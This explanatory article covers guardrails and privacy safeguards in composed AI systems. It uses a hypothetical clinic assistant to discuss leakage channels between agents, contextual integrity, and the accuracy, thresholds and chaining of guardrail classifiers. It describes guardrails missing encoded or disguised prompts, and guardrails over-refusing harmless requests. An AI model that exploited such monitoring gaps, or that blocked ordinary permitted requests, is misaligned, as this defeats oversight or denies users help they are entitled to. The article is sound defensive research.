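# Guardrails and privacy safeguards in composed AI systems

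## Composed AI systems and the data that moves through them

A composed AI system is a product that joins components such as AI models, databases and tools, which pass data to one another to complete a task. Researchers also call it a compound AI system, a name that *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. Some components are guardrails, which inspect data entering, leaving or moving inside the system and then pass, block or rewrite it. A guardrail may refuse a request for help with a crime, or remove a phone number from a message before another company's software receives it.

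### Why developers combine components

A composed AI system usually starts with a large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, an LLM has no information about events after its training, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and sometimes produces fluent but false statements. Chen and colleagues treat these limits as the main reason for adding other components. A database supplies current facts, a booking system makes reservations that the model cannot make alone, and another model may plan the task or check the result.

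Some researchers write a composed AI system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. The notation is descriptive and separates the parts from the connections between them. Those connections matter a great deal for privacy, because two clinics could buy identical models and databases and still send a patient's history to different places.

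Privacy can be a reason to build a system this way. In retrieval-augmented generation, when a question arrives, the software fetches documents from a store and gives both to the model. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) lists data privacy among the technique's benefits for organisations that run such systems on their own premises, since they can keep their records in a store they control.

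Retrieval can also expose sensitive information that a task doesn't need. In the standard version that Chen and colleagues describe, the software cuts documents into chunks, turns each chunk and the query into a vector (a list of numbers that represents meaning), and picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. A chunk can be close in meaning to the query without being needed to answer it, so a search for a patient's last appointment may well return a psychiatrist's notes. The risk grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out a task in several steps by calling tools or other models. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that an agent chooses what to look up as it goes, so nobody knows in advance which documents it will access.

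### A clinic's appointment assistant

A hypothetical clinic has an assistant on its website for booking appointments. A patient with a sore knee asks for a follow-up visit, preferably in the morning. Her medical record contains her knee scans, her insurance policy number, her Social Security number and a diagnosis of depression from some years ago.

1. An input guardrail checks her message for abuse and for attempts to trick the system, and lets it through.
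2. A coordinator, the model that divides up the work, queries the clinic's database and receives her record.
3. The coordinator sends a message to a second agent, asking it to find out whether her insurance covers the visit.
4. The second agent calls a tool that belongs to the insurer, and the tool returns a yes.
5. The coordinator books a slot and drafts a reply. An output guardrail checks the draft and releases it to the patient.
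6. Throughout, the system writes each step to a log.

The order is typical. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe a pipeline that runs from work on the query through retrieval and generation to compliance and fact checks on the answer. The clinic's guardrails stand at the entrance and the exit, which fits the narrow definition in Liu and colleagues' catalogue, where guardrails control a model's inputs and outputs. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, instead place checks at every stage of an agent's work, including its plans and its permission to use a tool. The clinic has no check between steps 2 and 4, where the medical record travels.

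### The channels, and what each recipient needs

A channel is any path by which data leaves a component. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) distinguishes seven channels in multi-agent systems, and all seven occur in the clinic.

| Channel | In the clinic | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Reply to the patient | Date, time, place, whether insurance covers the visit |
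| Message between agents | Coordinator to insurance agent | Policy number, type of visit, date |
| Tool call (data sent) | Insurance agent to the insurer's tool | Policy number, type of visit, date |
| Tool result (data returned) | Database to coordinator | Name, contact details, policy number, type of visit |
| | Insurer's tool to insurance agent | Yes or no |
| Shared memory | Notes that agents keep for later steps or later visits | Preferred times |
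| Log | Record of each step for technical staff | Which step ran, when, and whether it worked |
| Stored file | Entry in the clinic's calendar | Name, time, type of visit |

The right-hand column is a judgement, and a real clinic might dispute some of it. For example, an insurer may refuse to confirm cover without a code for the knee complaint. But no version of this task requires the diagnosis of depression or the Social Security number. El Yagoubi and colleagues likewise say that a scheduling agent needs the patient's name and preferences but not her diagnosis history.

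Guardrails also receive data. The input guardrail needs the text of the patient's message. The output guardrail needs the draft reply and, if it is meant to catch stray medical details, a way to recognise them.

An auditor who reads only the reply to the patient sees one channel out of seven. When El Yagoubi and colleagues audited real healthcare workflows, they found that a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. Such leaks were common in their benchmark, where messages between agents leaked at a rate of 68.8%, compared with 27.2% for final answers.

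Regulators have begun to ask for such an inventory. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents that requires the organisation in charge of the data to design and document its data flows, according to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes to a party or component with different rights to it. The clinic has one at step 4, where data goes to the insurer, and others at steps 1 and 5, where data passes between the patient and the clinic. The patient has a right to her own information, but the clinic has to be sure that she is the person at the keyboard.

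Other boundaries depend on who owns each part of the system. If the clinic rents its language model from another company, that company may receive the text of the record whenever the coordinator works on it. If the software runs on rented servers, the server owner's administrators may have access to the machines. For this reason, Banerjee and colleagues list platform owners, model owners, hardware manufacturers and third-party software developers as separate parties. Divided ownership also makes mistakes harder to investigate. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that when different parties maintain the model, the retrieval system and the tools, another party may hold the logs that would explain a failure.

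A trust boundary can also run between two of the clinic's own components. The coordinator has permission to read the record, but the insurance agent has no reason to see most of it. So the message in step 3 crosses a trust boundary even if both agents run on the same machine.

### Exposure, leakage and harm

Exposure is the presence of sensitive data in a channel. Leakage is exposure that the channel's rules do not allow. Harm occurs later, and only if someone without authority obtains or exploits the data.

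In the clinic, the coordinator may have to see that the visit concerns a knee to choose the right doctor, which is exposure that the task requires. Leakage occurs if the coordinator then forwards the patient's diagnosis of depression to the insurance agent. The patient is harmed if the diagnosis reaches the insurer and the insurer raises her premium. El Yagoubi and colleagues measure leakage as a proxy for potential harm, so their leak rates are not the rates at which patients are harmed.

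Their formal definition starts from V, the set of sensitive fields in a person's file, and A, the subset that the task requires. A leak occurs when

∃ v ∈ V \ A, ∃ Cⱼ : sim(v, content(Cⱼ)) > τ

The condition is met when the similarity between some field outside the allowed set and the content of some channel Cⱼ exceeds a threshold τ. Because the test measures similarity instead of requiring an exact match, it can catch paraphrases, such as a message that the patient "takes medication for low mood".

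The definition's formula contains a single allowed set, A, but the accompanying text permits a different set for each channel, so a policy number might be allowed in a message and forbidden in a log. The second reading is more useful. Elsewhere, the same paper applies a stricter rule, treating everything in the file as unauthorised for internal transfer. Under that rule, even the policy number in step 3 would count as a leak if the file listed it as sensitive. The amount of leakage a test finds therefore depends a good deal on who specified A and how.

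### Data minimisation

Data minimisation is the rule that each recipient gets only the personal data its task needs. It goes further than confidentiality, which keeps data from outsiders. A message containing medical history that one of the clinic's own agents sends to another may never reach an outsider, but it creates another copy that an intruder could find.

Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to build data minimisation into their systems and, by default, to process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" standard, which requires healthcare organisations to take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the health information needed for the purpose.

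According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the American standard does not apply to disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment or to the patient herself. The doctor who examines the knee may therefore see the entire record. If a clinic needs the entire record for another purpose, its policies must say so and justify it, which would be hard to do for an assistant that only books appointments.

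### Contextual integrity

Minimisation requires that somebody has already decided which tasks are legitimate and who should perform them. Much of the research on language models and privacy approaches that decision through contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship (Nissenbaum, 2019, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*).

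A description of a flow needs five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information concerns), the type of information, and the conditions of transmission, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. These conditions include consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement, or a sale. Nissenbaum's example of a changed condition is a video camera in a public place. People there can see the passers-by who see them, but they cannot see who is watching through the camera, so the condition changes even if, as the camera's defenders argue, passers-by could see the same people anyway. If a description omits any of the five parts, two readers may judge the same flow differently.

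*Context Reasoner* (2025) arranges the parts in a one-sentence template, in which a sender transmits a subject's information to a recipient under a transmission principle. In a proper flow at the clinic, the insurance agent (sender) transmits the patient's (subject) policy number and type of visit (information) to the insurer's tool (recipient), on condition that the insurer uses them only to confirm cover for this visit (transmission principle). People expect this when they give a clinic their insurance details.

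If the same agent sends the same patient's diagnosis of depression to the same tool under the same condition, the flow is improper. Four parts are unchanged, but the information is different. She told a doctor about her depression to get treatment, and a knee appointment doesn't entitle the insurer to know about it.

A harder case is an insurer that receives the right data for the right reason and later uses it to set prices. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who helped formalise the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add the recipient's use of the data as a sixth part, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded.

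Contextual integrity differs from data minimisation because it judges a data flow by whether it is appropriate, not by how much data it carries. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy, and she does not count data leakage as a privacy harm in itself. A treating doctor's access to a patient's full record is appropriate, but telling the patient's employer even that she has an appointment on Tuesday is not.

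Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that applied the theory to language models and judged that eight had replaced its idea of privacy with another, such as minimisation, leakage of sensitive data or compliance with a statute. They add that an act may be legal and still violate someone's privacy, such as photographing a stranger on a train.

The same complaint would apply to AgentLeak, which invokes contextual integrity and then counts fields outside an allowed list. The complaint is fair as a reading of Nissenbaum, but it matters less for the tests themselves. A tester needs rules that a program can check, and an allowed list for each channel is a workable way to write norms down. The list becomes a problem when nobody has asked what the norms are. Researchers have taken norms from legislation and from surveys of what people find appropriate, and the two sources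 can disagree.

In Nissenbaum's account, people can also criticise the norms by asking whose interests they serve, which ethical and political values they affect, and whether they support the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which undermines the purpose of healthcare. The same test can also justify sharing information against a patient's wishes, for example when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

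### Two jobs for safeguards

Safeguards in a composed system have to prevent harmful use and keep personal data from going where it shouldn't. One measure often does both. For example, a guardrail that stops a stranger from persuading the assistant to reveal a patient's medical records prevents misuse and protects the patient's privacy.

The two jobs conflict over what to log. Suppose the assistant tells a patient with chest pain to wait three weeks for an appointment. To find out why, the clinic needs to know what the patient wrote, what the coordinator read in the record and what the guardrails let through. But a log containing all this is a second copy of the medical record, accessible to technical staff who have no part in treatment. The sparse log in the table above protects patients' privacy by recording only the names and times of steps, but it gives an investigator almost no information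 about what went wrong.

Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, call this conflict a paradox of traceability and give a medical agent as one example. They suggest layered audit trails, role-based access to incident records, and retention rules that separate routine data from evidence. These are proposals for research, and the group accepts that engineering alone will not settle how much privacy to give up for accountability. The clinic might keep full conversations for a month under restricted access and the bare list of steps for longer, but it would still have to decide whether a month is long enough for a missed heart attack to come to light.

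## How a guardrail component decides

Most guardrails decide whether to pass, block or rewrite a piece of data by scoring how likely it is to break a rule and comparing the score with a cut-off called the threshold. The kinds of guardrail differ mainly in how they compute the score, and therefore in the mistakes they tend to make.

### Pattern rules and trained classifiers

The simplest guardrail is a pattern rule, which searches raw text for a fixed arrangement of characters and returns a match or no match. A rule for US Social Security numbers looks for three digits, then two, then four, with hyphens between them. The rule runs almost instantly, and a developer can see exactly why it fired. But it matches characters rather than meaning, so it misses a number that a patient spells out in words and flags a product code with the same format.

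A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples labelled safe or unsafe. It takes a message, or a message and its reply, and returns a probability that the text is unsafe, sometimes with a category such as fraud or self-harm. Many current classifiers are small language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on one narrow task). Examples include Meta's Llama Guard series, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the research institute Ai2.

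Classifiers typically fail on material unlike their training examples. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead a lender. A classifier trained only on the word's everyday sense may well let the request through. Correcting the mistake requires retraining on new examples, because the classifier's rules exist only in its learned numerical weights.

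### Guardrails that read a written policy

A policy-reading guardrail is a general language model that receives the text to be judged, along with rules in ordinary language, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. The clinic from the earlier example could write a rule that its assistant may give appointment times but never a diagnosis. It could later change the rule by editing that sentence, without retraining the model. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a health startup wants to allow general wellness explanations and refuse diagnoses.

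OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy and judges the text in a single pass. CourtGuard instead stages an argument between copies of a language model:

1. The software retrieves the policy passages closest in meaning to the response under review.
2. One model argues that the response breaks the policy or could lead to real harm, and another argues that it doesn't. They exchange arguments for two rounds, and both have to base their case on the retrieved clauses.
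3. A judge model scores the regulatory threat from 1 to 3 and the practical threat from 1 to 3.
4. The software adds the scores. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

In its best configuration, CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy over eight sets of test cases, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 77% for Llama Guard 4. However, WildGuard, an ordinary classifier from 2024, reached 86% on the same tests, so the debate adds very little accuracy on familiar kinds of harm. CourtGuard's advantage is that it can apply a new policy without being retrained. When Suleymanov and colleagues swapped in a policy on Wikipedia vandalism, it judged a sample of 100 edits with 90% accuracy.

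A policy reader usually fails by misreading the rules. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged harmless questions about investment products because it confused a general overview with unqualified financial advice. In another case, it passed crude sexual material because the material was framed as comic fiction. A retrieval step adds another way to fail, since a clause the software doesn't retrieve can't affect the verdict.

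### Guardrails that reason before answering

Some guardrails write out an analysis before they give a label. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called ARBITER, which generates the strongest case that a user's prompt is harmless, then the strongest case that it is harmful. It compares the two and returns a label. If the label is "unsafe", it also returns the phrases that led to it. Suppose someone asks the clinic how to see her husband's test results. The harmless reading is that she wants the consent form, and the harmful one is that she wants to look without his knowledge. Generating both readings makes the label less likely to depend on whichever comes first.

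A guardrail's written analysis can be plausible and still make its decision worse. Islam and colleagues trained guardrails on three datasets and tested each on all three, which gave nine comparisons for judging prompts. In all nine, with standard training, a guardrail that reasoned in the ordinary way scored below one that didn't reason. They attribute this to standard training giving every word of the output equal weight, so that hundreds of words of analysis influence the training far more than the one-word verdict, "safe" or "unsafe".

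ARBITER's training weights the parts of the output separately, and with that change it beat the version without reasoning in eight of the nine comparisons. But the experiment didn't include a guardrail with the new training and no reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the training alone.

### Rewriting requests and checking answers

A rewriting guardrail takes a request or an internal message and returns altered text instead of a verdict. It may delete words, replace them or add a warning. It often uses personal-data detectors to find the words to remove. In the clinic, it could reduce the coordinator's message to a policy number, a date and the type of visit before the insurance agent receives it. A typical failure is to remove something the task needs. For example, if the guardrail removes the name of a drug from a question about side effects, the model cannot answer the question.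 Such errors can be harder to notice than a refusal because the user still gets a reply.

A source check compares a draft answer with the documents that the system retrieved. It looks for a passage that supports each claim, then returns a label or score for whether the answer is grounded in the documents. IBM's Granite Guardian includes such a check among its detectors, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026).

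Source checks measure whether a reply agrees with the documents, not whether it is true. If the clinic's database holds an old phone number, a reply with that number passes, and a reply with the correct number from elsewhere fails. Source checks don't protect privacy either. A reply that reveals the patient's diagnosis of depression to the wrong person would pass, because her medical record supports it.

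### Scores and thresholds

Two measures describe how well a guardrail separates harmful from harmless material. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold makes the guardrail flag more harmful and harmless items, so recall and the false positive rate rise together, while raising the threshold reduces both.

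Choi and colleagues' results for the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma show how much the threshold matters. On prompts about finance, medicine and law, the model at its normal threshold wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts but missed 89.6% of harmful ones. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it caught 54.8% of the harmful prompts.

NVIDIA trained the Defensive variant of Aegis-Guard to treat borderline content as unsafe and the Permissive variant to treat it as safe. At their normal settings, the two variants appear quite different in quality.

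| On harmful and harmless prompts | Aegis-Guard Defensive | Aegis-Guard Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, normal setting | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Recall, normal setting | 78.1% | 52.5% |
| Recall with false positives held at 1% | 43.5% | 46.0% |
| Recall with false positives held at 5% | 75.4% | 75.6% |

When the variants are compared at the same false positive rate, the difference in recall almost disappears. They are about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but their makers wanted different levels of caution. A buyer who compared only recall would wrongly conclude that the Defensive variant was the better detector.

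A threshold that suits one kind of traffic may not suit another. Choi and colleagues' guardrail, ExpGuard, wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts in their specialist test, but an average of 14.8% on five public test sets. A clinic that took its threshold from a published benchmark could therefore have a real error rate several times higher than the benchmark's, so it would need to measure the rate on its own patients' messages.

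### Why most alarms can be false

Even a false positive rate of 1% can produce many more false alarms than correct detections when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The guardrail would flag about 90 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged | Passed |
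|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

The guardrail raises 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are correct. That is about one in 112. The share of alarms that are correct is called precision, and it follows from three numbers:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. In the example, precision is 0.9%. If half of all requests were harmful, the same guardrail would have a precision of 98.9%.

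Benchmarks usually contain a large share of harmful items, because testers need enough of them to measure recall. Precision measured on a benchmark can therefore be much higher than precision in a service whose users are mostly harmless. In the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged requests. If the guardrail blocks them, it refuses 9,999 harmless requests, a problem known as over-blocking or over-refusal. The people most affected are probably those whose ordinary questions resemble harmful ones, such as a patient who asks about an overdose because she has mixed up her tablets. If staff review each alarm, they read about 111 harmless messages for every harmful one. In a clinic, those messages contain health details that staff would otherwise never see. The developer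 can send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check, although putting several guardrails in a row creates other problems.

### Accuracy on prompts, reasoning and answers

TRACE, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, compares 18 guardrail models at three points: the user's prompt, the model's reasoning trace and the final response. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer, can contain harmful detail even when the answer is a refusal. In a composed system, that text may end up in a log or reach another agent, so checking only the answer could let harmful content through.

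Wu and colleagues collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. They ran the prompts through two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and through versions of both edited to suppress refusals. After removing incomplete cases, they had 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and response. Three larger models voted on whether each part was safe, and people reviewed the cases where no model in the majority could quote the passage behind its verdict.

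The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A guardrail gets a high F1 only if both are high.

| Guardrail | Year | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 2023 | 39.9% | 24.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2024 | 73.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 2024 | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 2025 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
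| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 2025 | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 2025 | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 2026 | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Average of all 18 | | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Reasoning traces were the hardest to judge; WildGuard scored almost 27 points lower on them than on prompts. Most of these guardrails were trained on prompts and final answers rather than traces. Newer releases aren't always better; Llama Guard 4 scored below its predecessor at all three stages.

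PolyGuard, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2, has the highest score on prompts. It missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates, the service with a million requests would get about 90 correct alarms and 91,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. A guardrail can therefore have an F1 above 90% and still raise too many false alarms for such a service to use it as an automatic block.

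The design may also make some guardrails look better than they are. The unsafe prompts come from a dataset called S-Eval and the safe ones from recorded conversations, so a guardrail might partly be telling the two sources apart rather than judging safety. Octopus, another of the 18, was trained on S-Eval data. One of the three models that voted on the labels belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family. PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard are built on Qwen models too, so they may make some of the same mistakes as that voter.

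Guardrails did much worse on prompts encoded to disguise their text, with an F1 of 4.6% for PolyGuard and 48.4% for YuFeng-XGuard. Only three of the guardrail families output reasons for their verdicts. When Wu and colleagues compared those reasons with the passages that justified the label, the best overlap score was 14.9%. A reviewer who relies on the stated reason to clear a false alarm would therefore often be checking the wrong part of the text.

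### Accuracy in finance, medicine and law

Choi and colleagues use a test of 2,275 items on finance, medicine and law, and report recall with the false positive rate held at 1%. Unlike F1, this measures what share of harmful requests a guardrail would catch at a rate of false alarms a developer could tolerate.

| Guardrail | Finance | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.3% | 21.4% | 36.9% | 35.5% |
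| WildGuard | 66.8% | 59.3% | 74.9% | 67.0% |
| ExpGuard | 86.5% | 83.7% | 88.5% | 86.2% |

Llama Guard 3 caught barely a third of the harmful prompts, and about a fifth of those in medicine. Older moderation services did worse. OpenAI's Moderation API, which screens for categories such as hate and violence, had an F1 of 0.5% on these prompts.

ExpGuard's lead over the others is probably smaller in practice than it appears here. Choi and colleagues built both its specialist training data and the test by taking technical terms from Wikipedia and having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write harmful and harmless prompts around them. ExpGuard was therefore trained on prompts very similar to those in the test. Three language models supplied the initial labels. Co-authors who work at a bank checked the finance items, but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest.

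ExpGuard's advantage also disappeared when the guardrails judged replies instead of prompts. At a 1% false positive rate, ExpGuard and WildGuard each caught 64.2% of harmful replies. On medical replies, WildGuard caught 47.7% and ExpGuard 42.7%. A clinic's output guardrail is the last check before a reply reaches the patient, so the results for medical replies matter more to a clinic than the 83.7% for prompts.

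A guardrail's results vary so much between public tests that a single figure means little. With the same 1% limit, WildGuard caught 91.0% of harmful prompts in XSTest, a set of short questions designed to reveal over-blocking, but only 4.6% in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 test set.

### How current the tested guardrails are

Choi and colleagues published in March 2026, but the language-model guardrails they compared with ExpGuard date from 2024 or earlier, so the 35.5% figure describes an old model. TRACE is more current, with eight guardrails from 2025 and three from 2026. Anyone can download all 18 guardrails, so the results don't cover the filters companies run privately around their most capable systems.

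ARBITER, from July 2026, is newer than the guardrails in either comparison. After training on data from the same collection as WildGuard's test set, it reached an F1 of 89.1% on that test, compared with 88.9% for the original WildGuard two years earlier. When Islam and colleagues trained it on ToxicChat instead, its score on the WildGuard test fell to 73.4%. Guardrails seem to have improved more in what they can inspect, such as reasoning traces, than in accuracy on the older tests, and the choice of training data still matters more than the year of release.

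### Cost and delay

A system can't release a reply until its guardrail has finished, so a slow guardrail delays every user. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a guardrail that writes out its reasoning takes longer. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) measured the effect on a single NVIDIA H100 processor.

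| Guardrail (8B) | How it decides | Delay per query | Tokens per query | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Label only | 111 ms | 3.7 | 75.6% |
| CoLaGuard | Reasoning in internal states | 342 ms | 12.9 | 83.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning | 4,408 ms | 289.4 | 83.8% |

Sai and colleagues first train their own model, CoLaGuard, to write out its reasoning, then replace the written steps one at a time with internal vectors that the model feeds back into itself. In use, it runs six of these internal steps and outputs the labels. It matches GuardReasoner's accuracy and runs nearly 13 times as fast, but it leaves no written reasoning for a reviewer to inspect. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that this could make biases from the training data harder to detect.

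The delays add up in a composed system. If the clinic put a guardrail at each of the first five steps of a booking and ran them one after another, GuardReasoner would add about 22 seconds, CoLaGuard 1.7 seconds and Llama Guard 3 about half a second. A patient might accept a two-second delay, but many would give up long before 22 seconds.

The extra time also may not add much accuracy. GuardReasoner's eight-point lead in the table is over Llama Guard 3, a weak baseline. WildGuard, which also gives labels without reasoning, averaged 82.5% on the same tests, only about a point behind GuardReasoner. Sai and colleagues don't report WildGuard's delay, but as a single-pass model of similar size, it should run at a speed much closer to Llama Guard 3's. On this evidence, written reasoning is hard to justify for routine checks of every message. It makes more sense for the few cases that a faster guardrail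 has already flagged, where a reviewer may want to read the reasoning.

### Advising the main model instead of blocking

If most alarms are false, the developer might prefer a response milder than refusal. Huang and colleagues propose that a guardrail should advise the main model and let it decide how to answer. Their guardrail, GuardAdvisor, reads the user's request and produces a label with a short explanation. If GuardAdvisor flags the request, the system adds the explanation to it as a warning before the main model answers.

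Huang and colleagues mainly argue that a blocking guardrail can override the rules the main model is supposed to follow. A company may allow its assistant to write romantic fiction or explain human reproduction, while a more conservative guardrail refuses both. If the guardrail advises the main model instead of blocking, the company's rules still govern the answer. In two examples they present, the advised model wrote a romantic but non-explicit piece and gave a brief factual explanation of reproduction, where a blocking guardrail would have refused.

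Advice can also improve answers to harmless requests. GuardAdvisor warns the main model about typing errors and about questions it can't honestly answer, such as a request for live weather. A language model used as a judge compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without the advice. It preferred the advised answer in 63.1% of cases with noisy text and 68.8% of cases testing honesty. Such judges can be unreliable, but these margins are large.

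GuardAdvisor correctly classified 95.1% of harmless prompts and 86.0% of harmful ones, compared with 91.7% and 89.1% for WildGuard. It therefore flags fewer harmless prompts but misses more harmful ones, which is a sensible choice if over-blocking is the main concern. This balance came from training. An earlier version caught 97.8% of harmful prompts but correctly classified only 69.0% of harmless ones.

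In the same test, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified only 57.1% of harmless prompts, but this figure should be treated with caution. ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set, both public, supply 70% of the harmless prompts, and Choi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 5.1% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 3.8% in WildGuard's set. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Huang and colleagues count all 1,725 WildGuard prompts as harmless, while Choi and colleagues' test treats some of that set as harmful. The claim that existing guardrails refuse nearly half of harmless requests depends on the 57.1% figure, though the case for advice does not.

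The added delay is small when flagged requests are rare. Huang and colleagues assumed that the main model runs a second time on each harmful request. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, the total time rose by 2.7% when one request in a thousand was harmful and by 8.3% when one in ten was.

The weak point is safety. Huang and colleagues support it with a theoretical bound, not a measured rate of harmful answers after a warning:

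risk with advice ≤ risk with blocking + β

β is the largest probability that the main model gives a harmful answer despite the warning. They argue that clear explanations make β very small, and they show that it becomes zero if the software forces the model to begin with a refusal. But forcing a refusal is blocking under another name. Without it, safety depends on the main model's judgement, and the attacker's text reaches that model together with the warning.

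Suppose that, in the earlier example, the main model ignores one warning in ten. Of the 90 harmful requests that the guardrail catches, 9 would then get a harmful answer, but the 9,999 people whose requests were falsely flagged might get a useful reply. This trade-off seems good if the harm is an offensive joke, but terrible if a stranger gets to read someone's medical records.

A developer could block requests with high scores and warn the model about those in the middle, much as CourtGuard separates unsafe from borderline cases. The choice should also depend on where the guardrail sits in the system. If a patient asks an awkward question, a warning lets the model give a cautious answer that can still help. But if the clinic's coordinator is about to send a full medical record to the insurance agent, a block is better, because the model may ignore a warning and the clinic may be unable to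 get the data back.

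## What happens when guardrails are chained

A developer who is unhappy with one guardrail will often add another. The clinic could check the patient's message, the retrieved record, the message to the insurance agent, the call to the insurer and the final reply, and stop the booking if any of the five checks flags a problem. The clinic couldn't judge how well this chain works from the suppliers' accuracy figures, because those figures don't cover whether the checks err on the same cases or what happens to the data between checks.

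### Adding false alarms, multiplying misses

Suppose each of n checks has a false positive rate of f, so a harmless request passes one check with probability 1 − f. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check makes a mistake by another no more or less likely, the request passes all n checks with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chain therefore stops this share of harmless requests:

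1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If five chained checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block about 9.6%. At a clinic with 1,000 harmless bookings a day, that is about 96 blocked bookings, compared with 20 for a single check. The share is lower when the checks tend to block the same bookings. It would be 2% if all five blocked exactly the same ones, and 10% if no two ever blocked the same one.

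Chaining guardrails can reduce misses, because a harmful request gets through only if every check misses it. If three checks each miss 20% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If they all miss the same requests, they still miss 20%, and two of the checks catch nothing new.

This multiplication is the usual argument for defence in depth, the practice of stacking protections so that one may work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that redundant layers can dramatically reduce the probability of failure. The size of the reduction depends on how much the layers' failures overlap and on how the system combines their verdicts. The table assumes three independent checks, each with a 2% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate.

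| Rule | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 2% | 20% |
| Block if any of three objects | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Block if at least two object | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Block only if all three object | 0.0008% | 48.8% |

If the errors overlap completely, every row becomes identical to the first.

### How far guardrail errors overlap

For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the joint miss rate is

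m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is zero, only the product remains. The joint rate can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%, which combine to 0.5% if independent and to as much as 5% if not. Two chains could therefore have identical parts on paper and differ tenfold in practice.

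Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured the overlap for checks on agents' actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The stack had a layer of 174 pattern rules and four LLM judges, which are language models that decide whether an action breaks a rule. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 were ones the stack should block.

| Pair of checks | Missed alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
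|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
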